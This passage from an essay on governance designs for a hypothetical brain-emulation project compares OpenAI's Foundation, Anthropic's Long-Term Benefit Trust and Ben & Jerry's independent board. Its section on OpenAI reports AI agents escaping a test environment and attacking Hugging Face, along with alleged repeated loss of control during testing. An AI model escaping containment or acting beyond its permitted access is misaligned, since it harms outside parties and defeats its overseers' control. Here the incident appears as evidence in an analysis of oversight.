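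Kolter testified that the safety committee had formally requested delays to two releases, and had delayed others by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is an odd way to describe the Foundation, because its main remaining power as the parent is over safety.

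A much harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. Not For Private Gain (2026) gives a timeline of missed warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's own responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. It took OpenAI a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

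The public does not know whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee can halt the release of a model, but these models had not been released. An emulation project could also do its worst damage before any release, by running copies that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

In the same report, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against the states' conditions. These are some of its findings from September 2026:

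| Condition | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove company directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
| Safety committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| Company gives the Foundation staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for oversight, and no chief executive |
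| Majority of company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Many have business links to OpenAI |
| Second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | The deadline was in late October |
| Company publishes a yearly report | To be determined | The first report was not yet out |

The coalition campaigns for stronger nonprofit control and relied on public information, so "potentially noncompliant" is not proof of a breach. Its finding about staff is still worrying, because a few part-time directors would struggle to supervise a company with thousands of employees.

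On 9 September the Foundation appointed its second nonprofit-only director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page from October 2026, accepts that his appointment met the memorandum's condition. Strictly, the memorandum called for a "current" director to move to the nonprofit's board alone. The Foundation gained a well-qualified director, but because he was new, none of the existing directors had to give up a seat on the company's board.

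On 16 November California sued the Foundation and the company. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public statements and redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

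The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which can apply to a company with no nonprofit parent. If the state's allegations about the subpoenas are right, it did not get the information it wanted from the regular meetings required in 2025.

OpenAI may also soon have many more shareholders. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that by June OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

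### Is the Foundation's control real?

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger legal powers than most guardians. It chooses every company director, and nobody can buy that right on the stock market. The safety committee has delayed releases without a dispute. Both attorneys general have enforceable commitments from OpenAI, and two of the Foundation's directors have no duty to the company's shareholders. The Foundation is also in no danger of running out of money. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the Foundation is now the biggest charity in the country.

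OpenAI says it has nearly the same people on both boards to avoid "fragmented governance". This overlap means that the people who supervise the company know what is going on there. A separate board with no access to the company might be easier to mislead, as the 2023 board believed it had been.

The case against starts with the same overlap. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the other two, Kolter and Christiano, wanted to replace the company's directors, they would need six votes, including their own, so at least four directors would have to vote to remove a board they sit on. One of the nine is Altman, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors largely defer to him.

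Some directors also have business interests in OpenAI's decisions. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Taylor runs a company that partners with OpenAI. These links make it harder to trust a board that decides which of its own members are independent, though they do not show that anyone acted improperly.

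Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, the special stock mainly protects those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid from Musk.

The Foundation can therefore restrain investors much better than it can restrain executives. A hostile buyer would struggle to take over OpenAI. A chief executive who kept the confidence of nine directors who sit on both boards would face far less resistance, except from the safety committee, which can act only on what it knows. This would be a serious weakness in an emulation project, because an executive who controlled the machines might not need a buyer's money.

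### What an emulation charter should copy and avoid

The charter should copy OpenAI's separation of board appointments from ownership. A nonprofit parent could hold one special share that let it appoint every company director, and keep that share however much money the project raised. The charter should also bar directors from considering investors' returns when they vote on a protected decision, and let the parent decide what staff and access it needs. The parent should be a charity if its purpose qualifies, because an attorney general would then be a useful second enforcer.

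The power to halt releases needs to extend to halting runs, because an emulation can suffer, escape or help an executive take control before the project releases anything. The parent's safety committee should have its own engineers, live access to the computing records and a way to pause the machines without going through the chief executive. The contract that gives it these powers should be public.

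As with a purpose trust, the two boards should share no voting members. One company director could attend the parent's meetings to answer questions, and guardians could observe the company's meetings. This would give them the information that OpenAI wants from having directors serve on both boards. The chief executive should never sit on the parent's board. Guardians should have no shares in the project or its suppliers. The parent should have no bonus like the Foundation's extra shares, because it would reward the parent for fast growth.

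The parent shouldn't be able to surrender its special share just by giving notice. The charter could require a court and every enforcer to approve any surrender, as the draft trust deed does for removing a protected decision.

Most of all, the guardians need to be able to survive a dismissal. Before they vote to remove a chief executive, they should have:

1. a written record of the reasons, checked by their own lawyer, and a version that they can publish the same day
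2. an interim chief executive who has seen the evidence and agreed to stay for at least six months
3. working copies of every encryption key, and a host that has agreed to take instructions from them
4. enough cash for a year, including pay for employees if a share sale falls through
5. contracts that suspend a supplier's licence if it uses the dispute to hire the project's staff.

The last item would be hard to negotiate with a company as large as Microsoft. Using several suppliers would be easier, with no single one having a licence, computers and jobs to offer.

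#### The same crisis with emulated staff

An emulation project might employ 30 humans and 70 copies of two people. If its guardians dismissed the chief executive on a Friday afternoon, copies running at five times natural speed could get through five days of argument by Saturday afternoon, while the guardians would have had only one day.

The copies may have no way to leave, but a rival that already had the template files, a licence to run them and enough computers could start another 70 copies itself. It wouldn't have to persuade hundreds of people to move, as Microsoft had to.

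A letter from the staff would also be hard to interpret. Seventy signatures might represent only two opinions if the signers were copies of two people. A chief executive who still had access to the machines could add signatures by making more copies, or could reset any copy that refused to sign and tell it only one side of the dispute.

The host could put pressure on the guardians even if it had no opinion about who was right. On the earlier estimate, running 70 copies at that speed would cost $1.4 million to $5.6 million an hour. If the host demanded payment in advance, the guardians might have to choose between reinstating the executive and pausing everyone.

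If the guardians held the keys, however, they could win the kind of dispute that OpenAI's board lost. They could pause the copies, replace the executive and restart the staff from a state saved before the dispute, so that none of them remembered objecting. The guardians could do this even if they were wrong. In 2023 OpenAI's staff were able to force the board to reconsider. Whether or not the staff were right, an emulation project should not lose that check by accident.

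The charter should therefore bar anyone from copying, resetting, deleting or changing the speed of an emulated employee for 30 days after either side starts a dismissal. Pausing one during that time would need the agreement of an independent custodian. All staff would get the guardians' reasons and the executive's reply at the same time. The custodian would ask each copy for its view in private and report the results by template as well as by copy, so that the guardians could see whether 70 objections came from 70 templates or only two. The reserve would have to cover the computing bill for those 30 days, which would be about $1 billion to $4 billion at five times natural speed and roughly $200 million to $800 million at natural speed. The charter should therefore require emulated staff to run at natural speed before any dispute begins.

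## Choosing independent trustees who elect the board: the record of Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust, holds one share that lets its trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. No trustee is also a director, whereas most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company they supervise. The trust kept its power when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. An emulation project that wants both independent trustees and billions of dollars from investors could copy much of this arrangement. But as far as the public knows, the trustees have never used their power against Anthropic's leaders.

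### The 2023 design

Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the trust, then called a committee, into the company's first investment documents in 2021. Two years later, Anthropic published the finished design and its reasons. It argued that the general public, unlike customers and suppliers, cannot bargain with a company over harm it might do them, and that AI might do great good or harm to people who never deal with its developers. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but that form leaves directors answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic created the trust so that directors would also answer to people with no stake in its profits.

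Anthropic issued a new class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. The paper is by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who drafted the arrangement for Anthropic. The company promised the trust a majority within four years. It handed over power gradually because it wanted time to correct mistakes and thought a young company works best when few people have to agree.

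Five trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and trustees have since chosen their successors. The first group included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND.

The trust has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must balance investors' returns against the mission and the interests of people Anthropic affects. The draft deed for an emulation project instead makes preventing unaccountable control the first priority. A trustee who accepted a risky but profitable plan could defend it as a fair balance more easily under Anthropic's wording than under the draft deed.

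Anthropic expected the trustees to think about extreme events rather than intervene in ordinary business. They were also to make sure that executives had reasons to test models for catastrophic risks before rushing them to market. The certificate also entitles the trustees to advance notice of some major actions, but that notice does not give them the power to block those actions.

### The structure at the November 2026 listing

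The founders had no special votes until the listing. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed a plan to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The result appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
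| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

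The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. New share issues do not dilute the founders' 50.1 percent. In the *Fortune* article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that founders could give away 98 percent of their own shares and still have a say in how the group votes.

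If no majority of the founders agrees, their share splits in the same proportion as the Class A vote. For example, if three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders back it by 60 percent to 40, the founders' share also splits 60–40. The merger then passes, as it would without the founders' share.

The trust's share has no end date, but the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. TechCrunch reported, as relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), that the founders can also choose to give up control ten years after the listing.

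The same report describes a limit on the trust's power over one of its four directors, the "designated" director. If the trust nominates somebody for that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's staff. The trust can therefore fill three seats freely and the founders can fill three, so the designated director may hold the deciding vote.

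### Who decides in a dispute

On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when Anthropic's mission and commercial interests conflict. Who has that power depends on the decision.

#### Dismissing the chief executive

Anthropic's board appoints the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If an ordinary majority is enough to dismiss him, the four directors elected by the trust could do so over the objections of the other three. Those three are Amodei; his sister Daniela, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

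The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the company's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. If the four directors refused to act, the trustees could remove three of them and look for replacements who would. Replacing the designated director might require the staff's agreement, so Amodei's colleagues could decide whether he kept his job.

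An empty board seat also helps a chief executive, because it can lead to a tied vote, which would not dismiss him. One of the trust's seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still vacant in late October, which left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the certificate in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei presumably could not have broken a tie over his own job, but he could have broken ties on most other questions. It is unclear whether this rule survived the listing.

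It is also unclear whether Amodei would keep his part in the founders' share. Popular AI refers to a majority of the "continuing" founders, which may exclude anyone who no longer works at Anthropic. If he kept his vote, he and the other founders could re-elect him as a director, and the new chief executive would report to a board that included their predecessor.

#### Selling the company

Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a merger needs the approval of the board and then of shareholders holding a majority of the votes. The trust's directors could block a merger in the board vote if all four seats were filled and the four agreed, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote. If both groups approved, the public shareholders could not stop the sale. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share would hold 49.9 percent of the general vote and might not elect any directors.

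Public benefit status gives the directors a defence if they turn down a high takeover offer. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh considerations other than price, though their company's legal form does not require them to refuse.

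A sale of part of the business could be easier, because it would usually need only the board's approval. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, or when a majority of its shares will change hands. The trustees could then ask the directors they elected to stop the deal. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report published in German by Bilanz, reports that the trust can block important decisions. The 2023 documents mention only notice, so the trust probably exercises that power through the directors.

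#### Amending the charter

Under the ordinary amendment rules, founders with 50.1 percent of the vote could win the shareholder vote alone, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose the amendment. The trust would also normally have its own class vote on any amendment that damaged the rights of its share, so the founders' majority would not be enough to cancel its board seats.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). They could do this through the designated seat, if the nominating committee and staff rejected the trust's candidates until it offered somebody the founders liked. The founders' side would then have four of the seven directors and control the board, but this would not cancel the Class T share.

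The Class E shares may let employees do more. Anthropic says on the cover of its filing that they carry votes on "certain limited matters", but accounts of the filing differ on how broad these matters are. If they include amendments to the trust's powers, employees could protect the trust from the founders or help the founders weaken it. We can't clearly answer Stokel-Walker's question until Anthropic explains which changes each group can block.

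### The trust's own agreement

The company's certificate sets out the rights attached to the Class T share, but a separate trust agreement governs the trustees. Bilanz reported on 22 October 2026 that the trust's rules remained undisclosed. According to Zinner, the final prospectus then disclosed some of them. Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and can serve any number of one-year terms.

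A few people could therefore control the company. In early October 2026, only three of the five trustee seats were filled. If a majority of the trustees in office was enough to act, two people could have chosen most of the board of a company that investors had valued at $965 billion in May.

According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement also lets trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their work. Anthropic may refuse for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. This right is useful, but trustees have to know what to ask for, and executives make the first decision about what to withhold.

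The agreement also lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust. They could go to court if trustees abandoned its purpose, but would have little reason to sue trustees for being too lenient with Anthropic, the failure that most worries outsiders. An emulation project's trust should give this job to the two independent enforcers proposed earlier.

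A "Voting Agreement" involving the trust may limit it further by obliging it to appoint directors in a particular way. loops found references to the agreement in the certificate, but its text was not public in early October.

#### Which majorities could change or end it

The 2023 design included "failsafe" rules that let shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but gave no figures. The first figures came from the certificate, which Zach Stein-Perlman examined in 2024 on the website AI Lab Watch. The passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* requires one of two majorities:

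- 85 percent of all voting power, leaving out the trust's own stock and non-voting shares
- 75 percent of the founders' voting shares, half of the shares from the first major investment round (Series A), and 75 percent of the other investors' voting shares.

The second route would have given the founders a veto, since nobody could reach 75 percent of the founders' shares without most of the founders. It would also have let them act with a group of investors too small to reach 85 percent of all the votes.

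AI Lab Watch was unsure whether Anthropic had meant these rules or others in the unpublished trust agreement. By October 2026 the certificate seems to have had different rules. loops read the version adopted that September and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. That version let shareholders turn the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed and several classes approved by large majorities. Anthropic may have removed the override, or the two readers may have interpreted the rules differently. loops assumed that the trust agreement still contained a way to dissolve the trust.

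The 85 percent threshold still applies after the listing, but the route through particular investment rounds probably does not, because the company's new structure has no Series A class. 凤凰网 reports that once the founders' control ends, the trust will continue until 85 percent of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves. It is less clear whether shareholders can hold such a vote sooner. If the founders' 50.1 percent counted towards the total, the other shareholders could not reach 85 percent without them.

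The founders might be able to block the vote even without their special share. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which it set up for charitable giving, hold about a third of the company in nonvoting shares. The founders would therefore have around 15 percent of the Class A votes, almost exactly what they would need to block an 85 percent majority. But they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. If the recipients voted independently, the founders would keep only about 3 percent of the votes, and protecting the trust would depend on other shareholders.

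### What the trust has done

The trust's visible work is mainly appointing directors. It has appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. loops infers that it also appointed Chris Liddell, a former finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors, because the other seats were accounted for.

These appointments have sometimes been slow. The trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026, according to Zinner. Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment in April, and Kreps resigned in May, so the trust had four directors in office for at most seven weeks before October. The trust lacked its majority while it was choosing directors, though taking a few months to choose a good one may be worthwhile.

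Only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the first group of trustees. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees would have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the current four is known mainly for work on AI safety, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

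Independence is harder to judge from biographies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he favoured the company while he was a trustee, but trustees who hope for a job there have a reason to please its executives, even if they own no shares.

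#### The pause commitment

Anthropic once promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, it replaced that promise with nonbinding plans. The trust existed to consider long-term questions like this one. Under the company's safety policy, the board was to approve changes after consulting the trust, but the trustees did not say publicly what they had advised.

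The trustees may have said nothing publicly because they agreed that a pause by one company would achieve little while its competitors continued, or they may have objected in private and lost. They had no veto, and since Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, the directors they had elected probably could not have outvoted the others. The episode shows that Anthropic could drop a central safety promise without the public learning what the trustees thought, but it does not show that they were weak or had abandoned the mission.

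#### The founders' new share

The board also had to approve the founders' 50.1 percent share before the listing. The trust's directors held half of the occupied seats at the time, and Amodei had a conflict of interest, so the trust's directors could probably have blocked it. They may have accepted it because it protected the company from short-term investors. It also gave the founders lasting control of the general vote, which makes them harder to overrule if they turn against the mission.

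### Is the trust powerless?

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet offering it as an example for others. The designers had to make the trust hard to remove without making its mistakes permanent. A failsafe protects investors if the trustees behave badly or misjudge a crisis. Fortune (2026) relays an argument that OpenAI's board harmed both investors and its own mission in 2023, since the safety-minded directors lost their seats and Altman kept his job.

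In 2024, Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the failsafe might leave shareholders in charge. Nobody outside the company knew then how large a majority they needed, and he suspected that a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might provide much of it. Even if shareholders never used this power, trustees who knew about it might avoid upsetting them. He also thought Anthropic would have published the trust agreement if its terms were strong. He objected to the secrecy but was not asking for trustees whom nobody could remove.

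Readers disagreed about whether the trust was "powerless". One argued that legal and political limits are normal, and that the trust would be powerless only if investors could override it easily, for instance by a simple majority, which the reader thought less than 5 percent likely. Another replied that OpenAI's board also had some legal powers, but legal and political limits left it effectively powerless to remove Altman. A third suggested that the terms might be secret because they were strong and could frighten investors who remembered OpenAI's crisis. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic had advertised the trust's independence and had never offered this explanation.

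Later evidence mostly supports the first reader's view of the trust's legal strength. Ending the trust appears to take far more than a simple majority, and Amazon's and Google's shares carry no general votes. But if those companies sold their shares, the buyers would generally get votes, so the number of people who could join an 85 percent majority may grow. Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy has held up better, since the rules were still undisclosed more than two years later.

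He was most worried about investors, but founders and employees now look more likely to limit the trust. Outside investors cannot elect a majority of directors even if they all agree. The founders already choose three directors, and the staff may help choose a fourth. This may be good for safety while the founders believe in the mission, as they say they do, but the trust matters most if they stop believing in the mission.

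### What this form would secure for an emulation project

A purpose trust could hold every voting share until the project began raising money for the human stage. A share like Class T would then be useful, because the trust could give investors voting shares but keep the right to elect most of the board. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its listing without giving up any of its trust's board seats, so large investors will evidently accept such terms from a company they badly want to own. They may not accept them from a brain emulation company with no revenue.

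The trustees should have all their powers before the project chooses its first brain donor. Anthropic let its trust's power grow as the company raised money. If the project did the same and fundraising went slowly, the first human template might exist before the trustees could elect a majority of the board.

#### Power over decisions, and over time

Electing directors is a slow way to stop something. Trustees might need weeks to replace a director who let an executive copy a template, and by then the copy could be running on somebody else's computers. Each of the ten protected decisions should therefore require the trust's consent, not just notice to the trust. The trust also needs a faster way to act in an emergency. Fan and Nguyen, in a law review article that compares OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that the law require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. An emulation charter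 could create one that reported to the trustees and could pause the machines.

Vacancies should never shift control to the executives. The charter could name a substitute for each of the trust's directors, who would take over the day the seat became empty and serve until the trustees appointed a new director. If a trustee's place stays empty for 90 days, the enforcers should fill it. The chief executive should not be able to break a tie on any protected decision.

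A trustee should also have to wait five years before working for the project or one of its main suppliers. This would exclude some good candidates, since people who understand brain emulation will often want to work on it. To soften the rule, the charter could require proper pay for trustees and let them advise universities and public bodies in the meantime. At least one trustee should understand neuroscience, and another should understand computer security, so that the trustees don't depend on the executives to tell them what is dangerous.

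The project should publish the trust agreement on its first day, along with any contract that limits how the trustees vote. Donors are deciding who will control copies of their minds, and they cannot judge that from a summary. The project could keep customers' names and security details in private schedules.

#### A staff vote when staff can be copied

Giving employees a vote on one director makes some sense at Anthropic, because staff could resist a trustee's bad choice without having to threaten to resign together, the way OpenAI's employees did. In an emulation project, the same rule could let an executive create more voters by copying emulated employees.

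The earlier example had 30 human employees and 70 copies of two people, 35 of each. Suppose each employee has one vote, and the trust wants to replace the designated director. If all the humans and all the copies of the first person support the trust, it wins by 65 votes to 35. But if the chief executive started 31 more copies of the second person, the trust would lose by 65 to 66. On the earlier estimate, running those copies at natural speed for a day would cost about $3 million to $12 million, which is very little for what may be the deciding seat on the board.

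The charter could give all copies of one template a single shared vote, as in the earlier proposal for public elections. The vote in the example would then be 31 to 1. But copies with different jobs and experiences may disagree, and a single vote would hide that. It would be safer to give staff no vote on the board's composition and require the trustees to hear their objections before choosing a director. If emulations later gained legal rights as employees, the trustees could ask the court and the enforcers to approve a voting rule that nobody could manipulate by making copies.

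#### Founders who never leave

A founders' share could help an emulation project resist investors during its long search for a working technique. But it would also leave control with the people who chose the first templates, know the machines best and might be hard to refuse. The founders should have no vote on protected decisions, and they should never be able to elect enough directors to outvote the trust's, even when some of the trust's seats are empty.

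Anthropic's share lapses when fewer than three founders remain. This rule relies on founders eventually retiring or dying, but an emulation might claim a dead founder's place. If the other founders accepted the claim, the number might never fall below three. The charter should count only founders who are alive in their original bodies, and the share should expire on a fixed date even if all of them are still alive.

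## Deciding who can remove the guardians

Guardians with enough power to stop a founder can also wreck the project. If nobody can remove them, a reckless group can stay in office while the company collapses, and anyone who wins them over controls the protected decisions for as long as they serve. If investors can remove them, guardians may stop turning down profitable deals for fear of losing their posts. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, provides the longest test of guardians whom an owner had no agreed way to dismiss.

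### Ben & Jerry's

#### The agreement of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign for social causes. Its share price halved during the 1990s, which attracted buyers. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) describes how the consumer goods group Unilever won in 2000 with an offer of $43.60 a share. A group that included Cohen had offered $38.

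The board wanted protection for the company's social mission, so Unilever agreed to share control. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever filled two of the new board's 11 seats. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own successors and could be removed only if a majority of them requested it. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could block uses of the brand that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff ultimately reported.

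The agreement had no rule for decisions that involved both the mission and the business. Van den Hoek points out that it also had no procedure for changing the arrangement.

#### Two quiet decades

For about 20 years the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by their account Unilever dropped the plan. The company also kept campaigning, and in 2017 it stopped selling two scoops of the same flavour in Australia to protest against the country's refusal to legalise same-sex marriage.

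The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever, but they never had to find out whether they would win.

#### The licence decision

Anuradha Mittal became chair of Ben & Jerry's board in 2018. In 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence, kept supplying the settlements, apparently because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers over where they live. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

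Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors did not control the company's website, so they sent their objection to NBC News.

#### The losses

Unilever's shares soon fell by up to 6 percent, reducing its market value by almost $10 billion. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure measures the cost of the licence decision alone, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time and the longer period includes its failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK.

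American states ordered their pension funds to sell almost $1 billion of Unilever investments in protest. This was less than 1 percent of Unilever's value, so the sales probably caused little of the fall. Unilever also faced lawsuits in two countries and criticism from senators. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who had urged it to end the boycott, joined its board in July 2022. The decision clearly hurt Unilever, but nobody has shown by how much.

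#### The override

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit from Zinger by transferring the Israeli and West Bank business to him, including the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger had needed the company's consent to renew his licence, but after the transfer he no longer needed anyone's consent. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 on 1 July to sue Unilever, whose two appointees voted against. Unilever replied that the deal had already closed.

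In a settlement with the directors that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two sides then fought over those payments too. In November 2024 the directors sued again, and also accused Unilever of blocking the company's statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring the company.

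#### The spin-off

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025, and kept 19.9 percent of it, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Magnum then gave Ben & Jerry's independent directors a nine-year term limit that counted the years they had already served. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that this removed three directors, including Mittal. Three more resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The two remaining directors had links to the parent company or Unilever.

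The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company, lost its funding in 2025 and had to leave its office in July 2026. According to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026), it will suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless a court rules in its favour.

In August 2026 the company named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports Cohen's view that the appointments were improper and would undermine the mission's independence. A company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

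In spring 2025, van den Hoek argued that board seats protected the mission much better than promises in a contract. That was a fair reading of the first 25 years, but within a year Magnum emptied the seats by changing the rules on who could hold them. An emulation project should put its trustees' eligibility rules in the trust deed, where the company cannot change them.

### Too little or too much

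Most critics of guardians expect them to do too little to protect the mission. Guardians earn nothing extra for protecting it, while investors, founders and staff all press them to give way. Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue that guardians may also do too much, because they do not bear the consequences of a bad decision and nobody can dismiss them for it. In the worst case, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

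Fried and Reiter describe two companies where directors' attempts to protect the mission backfired. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the West Bank, but Avi Zinger, the company's Israeli licensee, ended up with a permanent right to sell there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days, and researchers with a reputation for caution later left. Fried and Reiter therefore see a strong case for a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, a clause that lets investors remove the guardians. They expect guardians who could lose their posts to avoid extreme decisions. They also think investors would hesitate to dismiss guardians who were protecting humanity from a real danger.

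#### How strong is the evidence?

The argument rests on three companies, one of which has not had a crisis. Even if these were a random sample of such companies, two failures out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's may have failed because the directors had only some of the power they needed. They could announce the end of a licence, but they could not run the business or stop Unilever from giving it away. A clause allowing Unilever to dismiss them in 2021 would have helped investors by sparing the company an expensive year. It would not have helped the mission as the directors saw it, because the ice cream would still have been on sale in the West Bank.

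Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors had strayed from the company's historical mission, which covered causes such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk. But the mission statement that van den Hoek quotes also mentions injustice in "international communities" and support for nonviolent ways to achieve peace, so the directors had at least an arguable case that they had kept to the mission. This is another reason to write a narrower purpose clause.

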